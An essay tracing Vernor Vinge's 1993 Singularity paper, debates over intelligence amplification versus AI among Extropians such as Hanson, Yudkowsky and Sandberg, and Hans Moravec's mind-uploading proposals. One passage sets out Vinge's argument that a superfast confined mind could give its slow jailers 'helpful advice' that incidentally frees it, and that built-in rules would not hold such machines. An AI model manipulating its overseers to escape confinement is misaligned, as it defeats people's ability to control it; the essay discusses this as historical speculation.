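# Vernor Vinge, Hans Moravec and the early transhumanists on intelligence amplification as an alternative route to superhuman intelligence

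## What did Vinge propose in 1993?

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using computers, networks, interfaces or direct links to the brain to increase the mental abilities of a person or group. Artificial intelligence aims to build a machine that thinks by itself. Engineers have pursued both since the 1950s, and IA has usually looked like the more modest option because it seemed to offer only better tools. In 1993 Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued that people had underrated IA. He thought the first minds to exceed the human level might be enhanced people, and that their arrival would change history as much as that of a superhuman machine.

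Five years earlier, the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued in his book *Mind Children* that machines would succeed humanity, and that people could take part in that future only by becoming machines. The keenest readers of both arguments were transhumanists, who believe humans should use technology to exceed their biological limits.

### The occasion

Vinge made his case at a two-day symposium at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31, 1993. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it, and a volunteer group at Lewis ran it as an outlet for speculation that had no place in the agency's near-term hardware work. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the organizers picked four keynote speakers who had each contributed to two different fields. Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist as well as a well-known novelist. Moravec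 was picked for his work in robotics and his early ideas about using tethers in orbital transport. The other two were Carol Stoker, who studied Mars and worked on remotely operated robots at NASA, and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality.

So the audience had come to hear large claims, and Vinge made one. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicts that the means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended." The rest of the short essay is less categorical. It includes jokes and asides, and Vinge qualifies several of his main points with "probably" or "maybe."

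### What he meant by the Singularity

Vinge used the term "Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of entities more intelligent than humans. He chose the word because he expected existing models of the future to stop working at that point.

Vinge argued that if minds smarter than ours drive progress, progress will be much faster. Such minds could also create even smarter ones, in less time than people had needed to create the first, so the process would reinforce itself. He compared this to the earlier jump from animals to humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried in the real world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run those tests much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as humans are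 from the lower animals. Developments that people had thought were a million years away would likely come in the next century.

Vinge traced the word "singularity" to a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race." Vinge thought von Neumann still had in mind a great deal of ordinary progress, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, acceleration would leave people with a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

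The self-feeding part of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but did not expect the machine to be docile. He wrote that it would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

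Good wrote only about machines, but his argument applies to any designer who is better than today's designers. That designer could also be a sufficiently enhanced person or a sufficiently well-connected group of people, and Vinge's paper depends on this possibility.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
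- A large computer network, together with the people using it, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that one may reasonably count the user as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge treated the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain. This is partly right, but by his own account waking computers, waking networks and intimate interfaces all depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would set back all three. Only the biological route avoids this dependence, and he developed it least. He gave it one line in his list and never discussed drugs or genes for raising human intelligence in the paper. His closest proposal was to connect developing animal brains to simulated neural structures, which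 is really an extreme kind of interface.

Vinge's date also rests on hardware. Computers had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and he extrapolated that trend, relying on *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. Vinge therefore gave a range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. This is a better forecast than most of its kind because it gives dates against which it can be checked. It is looser than the abstract's famous "within thirty years," which would have ended in 2023. He gave no probabilities, so his confidence in the range is unclear.

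Vinge considered hardware necessary but not sufficient. He expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Until then, he wrote, critics of machine intelligence would get good press. He also described how the effort might fail. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because people could no longer automate the complicated design work needed for each new generation of chips. The world would have superb signal processing, but machines would never become self-aware.

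Vinge described signs that he expected to see if the Singularity was approaching. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, radical ideas took decades to reach the wider culture, and by 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. The Singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers, whom he imagined protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting parameters.

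### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," because of competition. He argued that every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids the work only ensures that someone else finishes first. He thought progress would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and deeply feared it.

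Vinge's argument that restraint would fail is strong for one country or company acting alone, but much weaker for all of them acting together. He asserted that joint restraint would fail too, but the only prohibition he mentioned comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*, and he did not examine any real technology that governments had tried to hold back. In the symposium's closing panel, which NASA printed in transcript, Stoker asked whether people actually wanted to arrive at a world where, fifty years on, their own machines had put them out of business. Krueger restated Vinge's point without answering the question, saying that the work had a momentum and that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go."

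Vinge also doubted that people could keep superhuman machines confined, or bind them with built-in rules, for long. Although he had ruled out both prevention and control, he thought people could still influence how superhuman intelligence began by setting the initial conditions. "Even the largest avalanche is triggered by small things," he wrote. He admitted that it might not be clear how best to do this. He then turned to ways of reaching superhuman intelligence by amplifying human intelligence.

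### Intelligence amplification

Vinge observed that when people talk about creating superhuman intelligence, they usually picture an AI project. He thought networks and human-computer interfaces could also produce it, though they seem more mundane. He called this alternative to AI Intelligence Amplification. The term covers the network and interface routes on his list but barely covers the biological one.

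Vinge defined IA very broadly. Whenever people get better at finding information or passing it on to others, they have in some sense improved on their natural intelligence. By this definition, IA was already happening all over the computer industry, mostly without its developers recognizing it as such. A programmer who improved a search tool or a mail system in 1993 was doing IA. Vinge gave the example of a person with a PhD at a good computer workstation, a team that "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence," even without a network connection.

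Vinge offered this as a plausible guess and cited no trial of it. If he was right, the example shifts what is measured from the person to the person plus the machine. If the pair scores higher than the person would alone, it is natural to call the pair more intelligent, even though the person's brain has not changed. But a perfect score would not necessarily put the pair beyond the human range. People write intelligence tests to sort unaided people, so the top of the scale is within human reach, and a pair that gets there has passed most individuals. That is still far from a user whom one could "reasonably" call superhuman. The definition covers both a better library catalog and a direct connection to the brain, and it doesn't specify at what point the user becomes superhuman.

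Vinge would probably have accepted this, because he was asking what a computer science department should try next, and an inclusive definition suited that question better than a strict one. He wanted researchers to see in network and interface work "something as profound" as AI, and potentially as wild. He thought they might then take on projects that had less immediate use than conventional interface design but led further along the IA path. His suggestions ranged from mixed human-computer chess teams to links with the nervous system.

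People at the symposium discussed everyday examples of the idea. According to NASA's published notes from a workshop there, the sculptor Rob Fisher told Vinge that he used computer modeling to produce his pieces and suggested that this was an example of what Vinge had described. Vinge agreed. Others cited the Internet as a relationship people already had with computers. They worried that universities, government and industry would come to depend on networks while the general public was left behind. Vinge and another participant answered that public access was growing, and pointed to the Cleveland Freenet, a local community network.

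Vinge wrote that he was not proposing that AI research be "ignored or less funded," since results in AI would often have uses in IA and vice versa. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), which appeared that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, keeps "ignored" but drops the remark about funding. He saw IA as an alternative route because it might lead to superhuman intelligence by itself, but he did not intend it to replace AI. He thought IA was very likely the easier route and had hoped to find it clearly safer, but he gave up that hope by the end of the paper.

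Two of Vinge's fellow speakers were less confident than he was that the partnership between people and computers would last. The panel's moderator, Geoffrey Landis, suggested that computers might be most useful as enhancers of intelligence, with people and machines each doing what the other did badly. According to NASA's transcript, Krueger said, "That may be an intermediate stage," and Moravec agreed.

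### Where the idea came from

The idea of amplifying intelligence was nearly forty years old by 1993. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote about it in 1956. He reasoned that intellectual power may be equivalent to the power to select the right option, and that a machine can amplify selection as an engine amplifies muscle. In Krippendorff's definition, Ashby's amplifier has one system that generates possible courses of action and another that selects among them using an external criterion. Information circulates between the two systems until an option meets the criterion.

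In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed a closer partnership, in which people would set the goals and frame the hypotheses while computers did the routine work in between. He kept an informal log of his own work and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on such work, which only got him into a position to think. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thought in the distant future, but he expected a "fairly long interim" of partnership first. In this he anticipated Krueger's remark in Ohio.

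Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the idea into a research program in his 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He looked for ways to give an individual direct help in understanding complex situations and solving problems. His 1963 version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defines augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it as needed and derive solutions.

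Vinge's source list includes none of the three, though the list is short and he may well have known their work. The precedents he cited for linking brains to computers were science fiction stories, one by Poul Anderson from 1962 and one of his own. In Vinge's story, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), experimenters give a chimpanzee human-level intelligence and a wireless link from his brain to a large database. The chimpanzee accidentally gets into the US government's main files and runs away. Vinge then tried to sell a sequel about the first human being with amplified intelligence. John W. Campbell, the editor who had published the first story, turned it down: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the 1993 paper, Vinge described a similar problem for science fiction writers in general, saying that those who tried to extrapolate carefully now felt "an opaque wall across the future."

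In Vinge's "True Names" (1981), an early and detailed picture of what other writers would call cyberspace, two hackers take over so much of a network's computing power that for a while they are more than human. He returned to the idea in a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, where he called the creation of the first ultraintelligent machine the Singularity, according to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, which misdates the column by ten years. By the time he spoke in Ohio, Vinge had been working on amplified minds for more than 25 years, mostly in stories.

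### The readers who took it up

Vinge attached a notice to the paper allowing anyone to copy, translate and distribute it whole, and it was soon available online as well as in print. Its most attentive readers included the Extropians, a transhumanist circle that had formed in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More. More and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow founded the journal *Extropy* in 1988, and a busy mailing list followed a few years later. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. Extropians wanted longer lives and greater intelligence, and many were libertarians who distrusted any government that might interfere with these goals. They had already been reading Moravec. Vinge gave them a mechanism and a date for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but they did not accept either uncritically. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, a regular on the list, collected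 a set of critical replies to Vinge for the journal's online edition.

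## Is amplifying people easier or safer than building AI?

Vinge thought IA was the easier route because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote that building up from within ourselves "ought to be easier" than working out what we are and then making machines that are all of that. An IA project starts with a working mind and only has to improve it.

Vinge's argument that IA is easier is convincing for modest improvements. A programmer can make people better at finding facts without knowing how they think. But Vinge was comparing ways to reach superhuman intelligence, and closer links to the brain require more understanding of how it works. By his own account, a slow link might work almost anywhere in the brain, because people would learn to use it. A fast link through the optic nerve would require knowledge of the fine-scale architecture of vision, and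 adding a new fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder still. So his argument shows that IA is easier to start, but gives much less reason to think it is an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence.

Vinge also offered "conjectural precedent" from biology. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, in which different organisms benefit from living together, is a great driving force in evolution. If both were right, new forms of life can grow out of old ones, and organisms can do better together than alone. Neither case shows that building on existing life is easier than starting afresh, because we have no other history of life for comparison. In Cairns-Smith's account, the adjunct replaced the crystals, which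 also makes it an awkward precedent for people who hope to stay in control.

### Smarter engineers and harder tasks

By Vinge's broad definition, people had been amplifying their intelligence for decades. Robin Hanson considered the results in his contribution to the discussion he organized in 1998. Computers and better communications had made engineers much "smarter," he wrote, yet Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had not accelerated. As the engineers improved, their tasks had become harder.

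Hanson thought this was the usual pattern. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra schooling eventually becomes less useful. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century, but at a steady rate. A one-time gain in intelligence should therefore produce a one-time jump in output, but not faster growth afterwards.

One could accept all of this and still believe that IA will reach the superhuman level before AI does. Hanson was disputing the runaway improvement that Vinge expected to follow, and his objection applies equally to machines that design machines. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and the record of computer-aided engineering shows little sign of that. That record isn't decisive, because chip designers probably needed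 better tools just to keep Moore's law going, so the tools may have helped a lot without speeding it up.

Vinge came to see diminishing returns as a serious way for the Singularity to fail. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that software effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Each equal gain in software effectiveness would then require multiplying the hardware's power by the same factor. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the AI version of this dispute at length online in late 2008.

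### Algernon's Law

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was still a teenager when he joined these arguments, had a different objection, about changes to the brain itself. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), he held that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the law after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon," whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

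The reasoning is that if one small change to the brain made people much more intelligent without side effects, a mutation would probably have produced it long ago and natural selection would have spread it. Since we don't have it, any simple change that does work presumably has side effects that outweighed the benefit for our ancestors.

Yudkowsky meant this as a design rule for people who wanted to enhance brains, and he listed ways around it. A trait that left our ancestors with fewer descendants may be tolerable now, because what benefits our genes doesn't necessarily benefit us. Designers can also combine changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, a combination that evolution would need eons to produce.

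His own plan was to accept the trade-off. He hypothesized that particular emotions evolved to activate particular mental abilities, so stimulating an emotional center over a long period might lead the brain to give more neurons to the matching ability and fewer to others. The result would be a "Specialist," a lopsided person who could do one thing better than anyone ever had. He proposed wiring up chimpanzees for a year and then children, with the children's own consent. He admitted that the side effects were basically impossible to predict.

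The programmer Hal Finney (2002) doubted that evolution had searched so thoroughly. Humans diverged in intelligence from the apes about a million years ago, or perhaps 50,000 generations. Bacteria that reproduce every hour go through that many in about six years, so some straightforward improvements could easily remain unfound. By then Yudkowsky had weakened the rule himself. He announced it without qualification in 1996, but his 2002 wording was that a simple enhancement is "probably" a disadvantage. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, later treated the evolutionary point as a heuristic for enhancement, which seems about right. They agreed that interventions in complex, poorly understood evolved systems often fail or backfire.

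Algernon's Law counts mostly against the biological route. It is a good reason to doubt that a pill or a single gene could produce genius, but it has little bearing on workstations or networks, because neither was ever available to evolution.

### Yudkowsky's case for AI

Yudkowsky soon put AI first. In *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that the first neurologically enhanced people would simply build AIs, "since it's easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one." This reverses Vinge's argument. Joe Jenkins, to whom he was replying, asked why anyone would have to untangle the evolved mind completely. This is a good question, since a partial improvement needs only partial understanding. Yudkowsky also said that designing a mind meant thinking until one understood what the brain does and how, and then programming it, so he accepted Vinge's premise that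 AI would require understanding the brain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned that premise in the 1998 discussion. He guessed that, given adequate hardware, methods such as neural networks and genetic algorithms would produce superintelligence fairly soon, perhaps within a few years. Yudkowsky regarded neural networks as a last resort. AI has since advanced mainly by training large neural networks that their builders only partly understand, which removes much of the advantage Vinge saw in starting from a human.

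In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) preferred AI for a different reason, based on his estimates of when each technology would arrive if progress continued at the current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 |
| Adults with brains altered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands linking mind and computer | 2020 |
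| People altered as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Mind uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to lead quickly to wars that might kill everyone. He thought only a greater-than-human mind could reliably prevent this, so the task was to get one by 2010, whatever kind it was. He thought AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, whereas uploading (copying how a brain works into a computer) would come decades too late.

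He expected headbands at the same time as AI and altered adults five years earlier, so his dates alone don't favor AI over IA. His case depends on the claim that money and effort could speed up AI more than IA. This is plausible, since a few programmers can start work on AI at once, while surgery on healthy brains is slow. But he thought the matter was urgent because he feared a nanotechnological war, and the weapons did not arrive when he expected.

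Some of Yudkowsky's fellow transhumanists thought his plan to pursue AI was reckless. In the thread that Yudkowsky (1999) answered in *Re: IA vs. AI*, a correspondent signing as den Otter called the AI approach close to suicidal and wanted to upload everyone on a project at the same moment. Another, who had been promoting IA, complained that this issue had alienated him from the movement more than any other. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could hold off nanotechnological war, AI and unauthorized uploading for long enough. Elsewhere in the thread he wrote that if uploading came first, he would be "a big uploading fan." He wasn't worried about a breakthrough in altering brains either, because he expected the altered people to take his side.

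### Vinge's doubts about safety

By the end of the paper, Vinge was sure only that his IA proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. He had three worries about their safety.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that IA for individuals creates "a rather sinister elite." Vinge also thought that people had evolved to see competition as deadly, even though losers in the modern world can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. An amplified person would keep that tendency, while a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. The egalitarian alternative, an Internet that wakes up together with all of humanity, avoids the elite. But he noted that some would see it as a nightmare, and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*. The magazine version drops this last point.

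The worry about aggression is the most damaging to the case for IA, because it reverses the usual assumption that human minds are safer than machines. But it assumes that a builder wants to make a benign machine and can do so. Vinge had argued a few pages earlier that competition would favor machines without safe rules, since rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable. If so, human aggression could get into the machines through their builders' choices.

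In 1998 Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, responded to the concern about an elite by asking how fast technologies spread. He agreed that an advantage that helps its owners get the next one will widen gaps, but only if new technologies appear faster than old ones reach everybody else. In the 1980s, when almost only the rich had mobile phones, Swedes called them the yuppie's teddy bear, but a decade later they no longer signaled status. Adoption seemed to be getting faster with each technology. People can also sell or teach what they know without losing it, and an advanced group gains from trading with a less advanced one.

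He also doubted that a small group could get far ahead in everything. As knowledge grows, each project needs more kinds of specialist, and he guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was somewhere between a small nation and the world economy. IA would strongly increase growth but could also do the same for the spread of knowledge, so he thought it was unclear whether IA would widen or narrow gaps.

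Sandberg's reply works well for search engines and interfaces that companies want to sell to everyone. It is weaker for a technology that makes its first users much better at inventing its successor, which a phone does not do. Vinge answered that the old geographical divisions might matter less, but that something like a third world could be scattered through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains.

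Max More expected superintelligence to come most likely from better integration of people and machines, and thought it could then spread quickly. Any lone superintelligence would be among billions of augmented humans and the corporations that employed them. It would need money and people's cooperation, and would have to work mostly at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved. More therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity," with large gains in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

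If More was right about the speed, much of the danger in IA would be manageable, because people could notice problems and respond. Vinge agreed that a soft takeoff, a slow passage from human-level to far greater intelligence, "would be ever so much safer." He hoped for one but expected a very fast transition. He most feared a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which two states would take bigger and bigger risks in the final hours because each was convinced that the first to create a superhuman intellect would win for good. That danger exists whether the intellect is a machine or an enhanced officer.

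### A dog's mind at high speed

Vinge's deeper doubt about IA concerned what an amplified person would become. He distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. The first, weak superhumanity, is a mind like ours that runs much faster. He introduced it to explain why he thought nobody could keep a superintelligence confined. If your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, you would have years to devise helpful advice that would incidentally free you. He added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years.

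Strong superhumanity differs from the human mind in kind. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He clearly thought it would not, unless someone rewired the mind first. He wrote that most speculation about superintelligence imagined only faster humans, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

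More used Vinge's dog example against him, arguing that if speed doesn't turn a dog's mind into a human one, it won't turn a human mind into a strongly superhuman one. The jump to a higher kind of mind might therefore be difficult even for very fast thinkers. Hanson doubted that the comparison applied to humans at all. He argued that animals fail to understand us because they lack general abstract thought and language. People have both, so we might understand much about more capable minds if someone explained them to us.

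Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still had the intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but said he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, a superhuman mind might resemble a human one at the top level and have extraordinarily good intuition, because vast processing went on below its awareness. An amplified person could fit that description fairly well.

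### Humans as their own successors

Vinge wrote that if we could tailor the Singularity to our most extravagant hopes, he would ask for humans to become their own successors, and for their knowledge of their roots to temper whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live as long as the universe could be made to last.

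He thought even this would dissolve the self. A mind that never gained capacity could not go on forever as a person, because within a few thousand years it would only be repeating itself, like a tape loop. To last, it would have to grow. The larger mind would still be everything the original was, but "so much vastly more," and it might eventually have little fellow-feeling for the soul it started as.

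His other reason was that strongly superhuman minds would probably communicate much faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could expand or shrink to suit the problem. It would then be hard to say where one person ended and another began.

Growth alone seems to me the weaker of the two reasons, since adults have outgrown the children they were and usually still care about them. Copying and merging have no such everyday parallel. They also affect the main attraction of IA, which was that people could take part in what came next. If taking part means becoming strongly superhuman, the person who hoped to benefit may no longer exist in any ordinary sense.

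Vinge did not conclude that this would be bad, because he thought the new era would be too different for ideas of good and evil that assume isolated, unchanging minds with slow links between them. In his view, knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. In an essay attached to his 1998 replies, he compared the future to bacteria, which swap genes so freely that losers often contribute to later solutions, and to corporations, which merge and split without many deaths. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the discussion, was less troubled by the loss and advised people to give up the idea of a fixed identity and think of themselves as a process.

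### Where Vinge and Yudkowsky ended up

By 2005 Vinge saw a clearer use for IA, as a way to try for a soft takeoff. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, and it might let them keep up as events approached the runaway. That would allow some thought and control even if it didn't slow anything down. Vinge still took humans' inherited aggression seriously, but now credited the argument about it to his friend Mike Gannis, who had joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge suggested encouraging public IA research, since nobody could ban secret military research, and spreading the benefits as widely as possible. He argued that humanity as a whole was already a source of greater-than-human wisdom.

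That talk listed five possible paths: AI, an Internet that comes to life, finely distributed networks of small devices, IA through interfaces, and IA through biology. Vinge also presented five scenarios in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) singled out the network of small devices, which he called Digital Gaia. It would consist of networked sensors, processors and controls embedded in people and in everything they make. He thought it a "clearcut, credible path" and kept his range of 2005 to 2030.

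He was less enthusiastic about IA by then. He thought that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded," though many enthusiasts found IA safe and comforting. Extreme IA could also come gradually. In the long run, he expected the machine side to have much more room to grow than the few billion people attached to it. Enhanced humans might keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them.

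Yudkowsky moved in the opposite direction. In 1999 he had told the IA supporters that his first allegiance was not to humanity, and he wanted AI as soon as possible. According to tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky now suggests human intelligence amplification as a way, or the main way, to avoid extinction by artificial general intelligence. This assumes that people have already delayed such AI for some time but cannot delay it forever. Timing still matters in his reasoning, but the danger to get ahead of is now AI rather than nanotechnology. tsvibt also expects amplification to reduce the risk of extinction, but points to the problem of value drift, in which enhancement changes what a person cares about.

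## Could people keep up by becoming machines?

Vinge hoped that enhanced people could keep pace with superhuman machines, at least early on. Hans Moravec, who ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, thought they would fall behind as long as they kept their biological brains. In *Mind Children* (1988), he proposed that people who did not want to be left out could move their minds into computers. He called this transmigration, though most later writers call it mind uploading. He adapted the argument into an article, *After Life* (1989).

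### Genes and culture

Moravec saw intelligent machines as the next step in a very long trend. For at least three billion years, evolution had built up information in genes by blind trial and error. Animals that could learn were able to try new behavior without needing a new body for each attempt, and people could use language to pass on what they learned. Culture then developed far faster than genes did, but it still needed living people to carry it. Moravec wrote in the book that "our DNA will find itself out of a job" once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, because culture would no longer depend on people to survive.

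Moravec welcomed this prospect because he considered culture the larger part of human inheritance. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he argued that people have both biological and cultural heredity, and that the cultural kind already contains far more information. Robots that learned our skills and shared our goals would be "the children of our minds." People who stayed biological could live on Earth as if on a nature preserve, subsidized from space, while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

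This shows how machines could carry on without us, but gives less reason to be glad about it. A robot could inherit all of human engineering and have no interest in anything people value. Moravec assumed that human values would shape the machines, but in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, an essay on personal identity, he also held that competition would keep changing any long-lived mind "in directions not of your own choosing." After enough generations, robots could lose whatever the first ones learned from us. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles added in *Wrestling with Transhumanism* that transhumanists rarely ask whether feelings that evolved for biological children would transfer to machines.

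### The retina estimate

To estimate when machines would catch up, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It was the best-understood major part of the human nervous system, and engineers had spent twenty years writing programs that did similar work, such as detecting lines and motion. About a million nerve fibers carry the retina's results to the brain, each delivering about ten results a second. A program needed at least 100 instructions to compute one such result. Matching the retina would therefore take:

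1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second

That was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave an estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain.

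He also found that the cost of a calculation had fallen a thousandfold every twenty years since the start of the century, or by half about every two years. The estimate of the brain's computing power was 10,000 times that of a Cray 2 and about a million times that of a desk computer. At his rate, a machine as powerful as the brain would be available for the price of a Cray 2 in 27 years and for the price of a desk computer in 40.

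| Machine | Date from his trend, starting in 1988 | Date in the book |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million supercomputer | about 2015 | before 2010 |
| $1,000 personal computer | 2028 | by 2030 |

His date for personal computers follows from the arithmetic, but his date for supercomputers is several years earlier than the arithmetic implies. Both kinds of computer arrived sooner than he predicted. In 2003 Virginia Tech passed 10 trillion arithmetic operations per second with a cluster of Apple computers that cost about $5 million. The graphics chip in Sony's PlayStation 5, which went on sale in 2020 for $499, is rated slightly above that speed. One H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, can do 67 trillion operations per second, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

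So the trend that Vinge borrowed from the book for his own forecast held up well, but Moravec's prediction about robots did not. In 1989 he expected inexpensive computers able to run a general-purpose robot by about 2000, with factories as the first big market, and no such industry appeared. In a February 1990 review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had warned that scientists knew too little about what different parts of the brain do for the extrapolation to carry much weight. Moravec defended the general approach in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), arguing that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that the article had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales, but complained that it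 did not address possible objections.

The estimate is also much less useful for uploading than for AI. Moravec counted the instructions an efficient program needs to do the retina's job, which takes far less computation than simulating the retina's cells. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses the more biologically detailed of two models that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues analyzed in their *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Emulating a human brain in real time with that model would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, over a million times Moravec's figure. Shortcuts might reduce this to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸, which is still at least 30,000 times his figure.

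### Why he rejected milder enhancement

Moravec considered keeping the human body and improving it, but he wrote that once engineers could build with any material, a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot." Even with a better brain, such a person would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure and is easily damaged by radiation. The person's neurons would still switch fewer than a thousand times a second, while computer components already switched billions of times.

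Moving a living brain into a robot body would solve most of the physical problems, but it would leave what Moravec considered the biggest handicap, "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain."

These are strong arguments about the long run, but they have little bearing on who gets past the human level first, which was Vinge's question. A second-rate robot could still be much cleverer than anyone alive in 1988. A brain's intelligence also isn't fixed in Vinge's sense if better computers can amplify it. Moravec expected that too, and in the book he described people and computers becoming partners and then growing so close that the boundary between them disappeared. But he thought it would matter little in the end whether humans were part of the result.

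### The operation

Moravec's best-known passage describes how a person might leave the brain behind while awake:

1. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top layer and record the pulses passing among its neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and runs it on a nearby computer, with the same inputs that the tissue receives. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly.
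3. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes override the tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient should notice no difference.
4. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty, the old body dies, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new body. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, which he wrote from the manuscript, the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought many of Moravec's ideas for building extremely small computers involved wishful thinking.

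The upload could then speed itself up a thousandfold, or ten thousandfold in the 1991 version. It would have time to research the pros and cons of catching a falling object before the object landed. Such a life might be extremely dull, so Moravec expected uploads to start by making themselves slower to get bored. They would then need more memory for their longer trains of thought. They could store copies in case of accidents, or travel between planets as a laser signal. A copy could go off on its own and later merge its memories with the original's. Two different people could also merge some of their memories.

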